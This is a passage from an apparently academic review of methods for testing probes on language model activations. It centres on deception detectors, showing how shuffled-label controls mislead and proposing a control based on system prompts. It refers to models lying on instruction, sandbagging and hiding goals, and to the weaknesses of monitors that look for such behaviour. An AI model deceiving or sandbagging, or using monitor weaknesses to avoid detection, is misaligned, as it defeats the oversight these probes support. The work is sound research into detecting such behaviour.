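| Burns and colleagues (CCS) | not reported | the model's own answers | linear only | yes | not reported |
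| *Inference-Time Intervention* | not reported | the model's unaltered answers | linear only | not for the main result | yes |
| Marks and Tegmark | not reported; probe for likely text | probability of the text | linear only | yes | yes |
| Zou and colleagues | not reported | the model's most probable answers | linear only | yes | yes |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | not reported; unrelated questions, random directions | not reported | linear only | yes | not reported |
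| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | not reported | not reported | linear only | yes | not reported |
| Cooney and colleagues | not reported | a judge reading the transcript, unrelated questions | not reported | yes | not reported |
| Kramár and colleagues (Gemini) | not reported | prompted Gemini models | both | yes | not reported |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues (FIBS) | not reported | text monitors | several designs | yes | not reported |

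None of the studies used a structured control (first column), but nearly all tested their probes on a new topic or dataset. The three interventions all date from 2023 and come from studies meant to change what a model says. Most of the later studies built detectors. According to Belinkov's review, an intervention is needed only to support a claim that the model uses the property, so most of the gaps in the last column are not failings.

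Several studies ran other kinds of controls. For example, MacDiarmid and colleagues used questions unrelated to danger, and Hollinsworth and colleagues used balanced transcripts. Each of these controls tests one rival explanation that the researchers had thought of. A control task is a more general test, measuring how well the probe can do when the labels have no meaning.

### Citing the critique and running the control

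By 2026, the critique was easy to find in the safety literature. Barez and colleagues devote one section of their safety survey to control tasks and selectivity, and another to methodological standards in probing. Yoo and Skapars, who studied how deception probes transfer, cite Hewitt and Liang for the point that high accuracy alone is weak evidence that a model represents a property. But the controls in their main experiments are other sets of principal components, and none trains a probe on arbitrary labels, as a control task requires. Citing the critique therefore doesn't show that a study ran a control task.

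Some researchers cite the critique as a reason to trust linear probes. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, describe these probes as simple enough to read what a state encodes rather than learn the task. They cite Hewitt and Liang, as well as Belinkov, in support, but still run structured controls. This was sensible, because even Hewitt and Liang's linear probe learned most of the random labels.

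Linear probes may be able to memorise even more easily in safety research than in linguistics. If an activation has d entries, a linear probe can fit any yes-or-no labelling of d + 1 examples, unless the examples lie in a special arrangement. Hewitt and Liang's probe took activations with 1,024 entries and had to tell thousands of word types apart. Safety probes often take activations with several thousand entries and have far fewer distinct prompts to tell apart. Cooney and colleagues' collection of prompted lies, one of the more varied, uses 128 system prompts (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation). If the responses to each system prompt have similar activations, the activations have more than enough entries for a linear probe to learn a separate label for each prompt.

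### Shuffling the labels of single examples

Some studies that use random labels shuffle them one example at a time. On held-out data, this cannot measure memorisation, although it is easy to mistake for a control task.

Suppose that a researcher labels each response in a dataset by tossing a coin, trains a probe on some of the responses and tests it on the rest. Nothing in the training data can help the probe predict the tosses for the test responses. If a share π of the test labels are positive and the probe marks a share q of the responses as positive, its expected accuracy is

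accuracy = qπ + (1 − q)(1 − π)

With π = ½ this is ½, whatever the value of q. A linear probe, an MLP and a lookup table all score 50%. So "selectivity" against such a control is

selectivity = accuracy − ½

and ranking probes by it is the same as ranking them by accuracy.

On Hewitt and Liang's control task, the linear probe was more selective than the MLP by 21.5 points. If they had instead given every word token its own random tag, both probes' control scores would have dropped to about chance. The MLP would then have been more selective by 0.1 points, and the evidence that it could memorise the vocabulary would have disappeared.

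A control score close to 50% is not reassuring either, because the design guarantees it. With 1,000 test examples, sampling error alone typically moves the score by about 1.6 points.

Shuffled labels are still useful for finding mistakes in an experiment, because a score clearly above chance means that information about the test labels has reached the probe or the researcher. This happens, for example, when the researcher uses the test data to choose the best layer. If a model had 80 layers and their results on shuffled labels were independent, the best layer would score nearly 54% on 1,000 test examples by luck. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the inflation would usually be smaller, but the same selection also inflates the score on the real labels.

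Shuffling labels can reveal duplicates only if all versions of a statement get the same random label. If a dataset has 1,000 statements, each in five paraphrases, and a random 80% of the sentences go into the training set, about 99.8% of the test sentences will have at least one paraphrase in training. Accuracy on the shuffled labels stays at 50% when each sentence gets its own random label, so the leak goes unnoticed. But if all five paraphrases of a statement share a random label, the shuffle becomes a control task, and a probe that recognises the statement can score far above 50%.

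Shuffling the labels also measures a probe's capacity if the researcher scores the probe on its training data, as Azaria and Mitchell did with SAPLMA. With shuffled labels, a different probe could have scored differently on the training data, but not on held-out data.

### Shuffled labels, random projections and word counts

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) ran three controls in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, a study of how language models assign responsibility and blame. Shuffling was the least informative of the three. In one of the study's stories, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are cleaning inside one. The platoon leader knows about the workers and chooses their building. The model has to judge how much each person is to blame.

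The researchers trained linear probes to predict five yes-or-no facts about each person, including whether the act was intentional and whether the person had a duty to prevent the harm. The probes used the model's activation just before it wrote its judgment. They approached 90% balanced accuracy for intention and duty in the three larger models.

For the first control, Yu and colleagues shuffled the training labels but not the test labels, and the probes stayed near chance, as expected. The researchers describe this control as a check that performance depends on matching labels to activations. They don't present the difference in performance between real and shuffled labels as selectivity.

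A control with shuffled labels would have needed many shuffles. A probe trained on shuffled labels is more or less a random direction, and the best of MacDiarmid and colleagues' random directions had separated their prompts well. Reversing that direction would give a score equally far below chance, so only the average over many shuffles has to be close to 50%.

The second control replaced each activation with 64 random weighted sums of its entries, so it measures how well a probe can still detect the property after this compression. The original probes generally did better, but Yu and colleagues point out that the control is not a chance baseline, because the sums still contain much of the original information.

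The third control left out the model and gave the same kind of classifier counts of short character sequences in the story, weighted so that sequences found in most stories count for less (TF-IDF). In the three larger models, the activation probes beat this classifier at most layers. The researchers do not claim this for the two smallest models.

This last comparison is the most useful because the opposite result was possible. But it puts the word-count classifier at a slight disadvantage. The model had written out its reasoning before the probe read its activation, so the probe may have used something in that reasoning, such as a remark that the platoon leader knew about the workers, while the classifier saw only the story. A fairer comparison would count the words of the reasoning too.

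Shuffled labels were a more informative control when Yu and colleagues altered the activations. The researchers moved each activation the same distance along three directions separately: the probe's direction, a random direction and the direction of a probe trained on shuffled labels. The design did not determine the effect of the last two in advance. A test passed only if the probe's direction shifted more than half of the judgments the way human attribution theory predicts, compared with each of the other directions and with the unaltered model. At 60% of the models' depth, 33 of the 50 combinations of model, judgment and property passed. At the final layer only nine did, although the probes still decoded the properties well there.

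### Random labels for positions in a chain of thought

Mehrafarin and Konstas adapted the control task to reasoning. They had a model work through a question step by step, using chain-of-thought. They then copied the activation at each token of the reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. If the second run gave the right answer, they labelled the activation "recovering", and otherwise "failed". They trained a linear probe to predict the label from the activation.

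The obvious shortcut here is position. Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by working out how far along it is. The researchers ran two controls for this:

1. Every activation at a given position gets the same random label, whichever question it comes from. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising positions.
2. The real labels change places at random among the activations at the same position. Each position keeps its real success rate, but which question succeeds becomes arbitrary.

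They tested on questions that were not in the training data. Positions recur in every question, so the first control meets Hewitt and Liang's requirement of structure. These are the average AUROCs over 25 reasoning tasks:

| Model | Real labels | Fixed random label per position | Real labels shuffled within each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

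Shuffling labels over the whole dataset would have put both controls at 0.50. In the actual results, a linear probe could recognise positions to some extent, and knowing how often each position succeeds added 0.03 to 0.05 over chance. Position therefore explains little of the probes' success. On the weakest task, judging causes, the Qwen probe scored only 0.524, slightly below its score with fixed random labels.

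The controls do not cover token identity. Numbers and phrases such as "Final Answer" recur across questions, just as positions do, and some kinds of token may recover the answer more often than others. Hewitt and Liang's original control, which assigns one random label to each word type, would show how well the probe can exploit token identity.

### A control task for deception transcripts

The same idea applies to deception probes if one can identify what recurs across the examples. The system prompt is the best candidate. Researchers usually elicit lies by asking a model many questions under the same few instructions. In Natarajan and colleagues' experiments, the choice of instructions affected probe performance far more than anything else they varied.

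Suppose a researcher has 20 system prompts that ask for honesty and 20 that ask for deception, and puts the same 60 questions to the model under each. The control would work like this:

1. Choose ten of the honest prompts and ten of the deceptive ones at random, and give these 20 the label 1. Give the other 20 the label 0.
2. Give every response the label of its system prompt, regardless of what the response says.
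3. Train a new probe of the same design on 50 of the questions and test it on the other ten, under the same 40 prompts.
4. Repeat with several random assignments and average the results.

Choosing equally from both groups keeps the control labels uncorrelated with deception. With only 40 prompts, tossing a coin for each would typically produce a positive or negative correlation of about 0.16 with the real labels, so the control would partly measure deception. Every system prompt appears in training, so a probe that recognises all of them could score 100% on the control task.

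These are invented results for three probes, in percent. The last column gives results from a separate test, in which the researcher leaves whole system prompts out of training and keeps the real labels.

| Probe | Real labels, new questions | Labels shuffled per response | Fixed random label per prompt | Selectivity | Real labels, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 96 | 50 | 91 | 5 | 72 |
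| Linear, restricted to five directions | 93 | 50 | 64 | 29 | 88 |
| MLP | 97 | 50 | 96 | 1 | 87 |

With shuffled labels as the control, the MLP looks best and the restricted probe worst, as they do by plain accuracy. The structured control shows that the full linear probe and the MLP could both have scored well by recognising the prompts. Testing on new prompts shows that the full linear probe probably did so, while the MLP mostly did not, even though it had more opportunity. Low selectivity therefore shows that a probe could have relied on recognising prompts, but only a test on new prompts can show whether it did.

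The control does not work when there are only two system prompts, as in the training data of Zou and colleagues and the first training set of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Two prompts can be labelled in four ways. Two of these give both prompts the same label, which leaves nothing to learn. The other two are the real labelling and its reverse, which a probe can learn equally well by changing the sign of its weights, so selectivity would be zero for every probe. With such data, no analysis can separate deception from the wording of one instruction, and the only remedy is to train on more instructions.

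Models also disobey. Suppose 1,000 responses under deceptive prompts contain 800 lies, and 1,000 under honest prompts contain 50. A detector that ignores the response and scores only the kind of prompt would have

AUROC = ½ (1 + 800/850 − 200/1,150) = 0.88

where the two fractions are the shares of all lies and of all honest answers that come from deceptive prompts. A probe with an AUROC of 0.93 on these transcripts would sound impressive, but 0.88 of it would be available to anyone who had read the instructions and skipped the answers. Mehrafarin and Konstas's second control fits this case. The researcher would exchange the real labels among responses to the same system prompt and see how much of the score survives. A simpler alternative is to calculate the AUROC separately within each prompt, where knowing the prompt is no help.

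### Does a detector need selectivity?

A developer who wants an alarm might reply that none of this matters if the alarm works on new data. This reply has considerable merit. Hewitt and Liang wanted to know what a network encodes, and using a detector doesn't require a claim about that. Testing on new data also addresses memorisation more directly than a control task does, because labels memorised for particular training prompts can't contribute to the detector's score if none of those prompts are in the test set.

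Selectivity would add little for a probe that checks requests to Gemini or Claude, because the probe's developers can test it on other attacks and on ordinary traffic.

The defence is weaker when the new data share a shortcut with the old, for example when both contain lies that followed an instruction to deceive. Measuring selectivity would not expose the shortcut either, because the instruction is a real regularity that a probe of very low capacity could pick up, and such a probe would be highly selective. The restricted probe in the invented example might fail completely on a model that lies without being told to. Researchers can catch this kind of error by testing the probe on data in which the instruction and the lie occur separately.

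Restricting a probe also does not reliably make it generalise. Yoo and Skapars improved their role-playing probe by limiting it to a few principal components, chosen with labelled examples from the test domain. When they instead chose the same number of components by largest variance, the probe did as well on the easiest of the three tests but much worse on the other two. Using the components that the original probe weighted most heavily left transfer about the same. When they used the components that best separated the classes in the test domain but learned the weights from role-playing, the probe did worse than chance on sandbagging. Which directions the probe used mattered more than how many. They did not measure selectivity or test the effect of removing the components from a running model.

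The strongest practical argument for a control task is that researchers can run one when suitable test data don't exist. Nobody has a collection of confirmed lies by a model that developed a hidden goal on its own. A control task needs only the training transcripts and one more round of training, and it can show that a probe with 96% accuracy could have reached that accuracy by recognising 40 prompts. Researchers would then have reason to collect more prompts before trusting the probe, although a good result on the control would not justify trusting it.

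Controls and transfer tests are also useful together. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested each of their probes on the 24 reasoning tasks it was not trained on. On Llama, the average AUROC was 0.663, compared with 0.518 for probes trained on labels shuffled within positions. On Qwen, the figures were 0.630 and 0.507. Because the control scores were near the chance level of 0.5, a pattern of positions common to all 25 tasks can account for only a small part of the result. The transfer test alone would have left that explanation open.

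The exemption for detectors no longer applies once a study draws conclusions about the model. The title of Azaria and Mitchell's paper, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, is a claim about what the model represents. They based it on a large MLP, which might have combined simpler features into a distinction that the model itself did not represent. A control task would not have settled this, because it measures how well a probe can memorise. Comparing the MLP with a linear probe would have helped. Marks and Tegmark later addressed much of the concern in a different way, by showing that linear probes transferred between topics.
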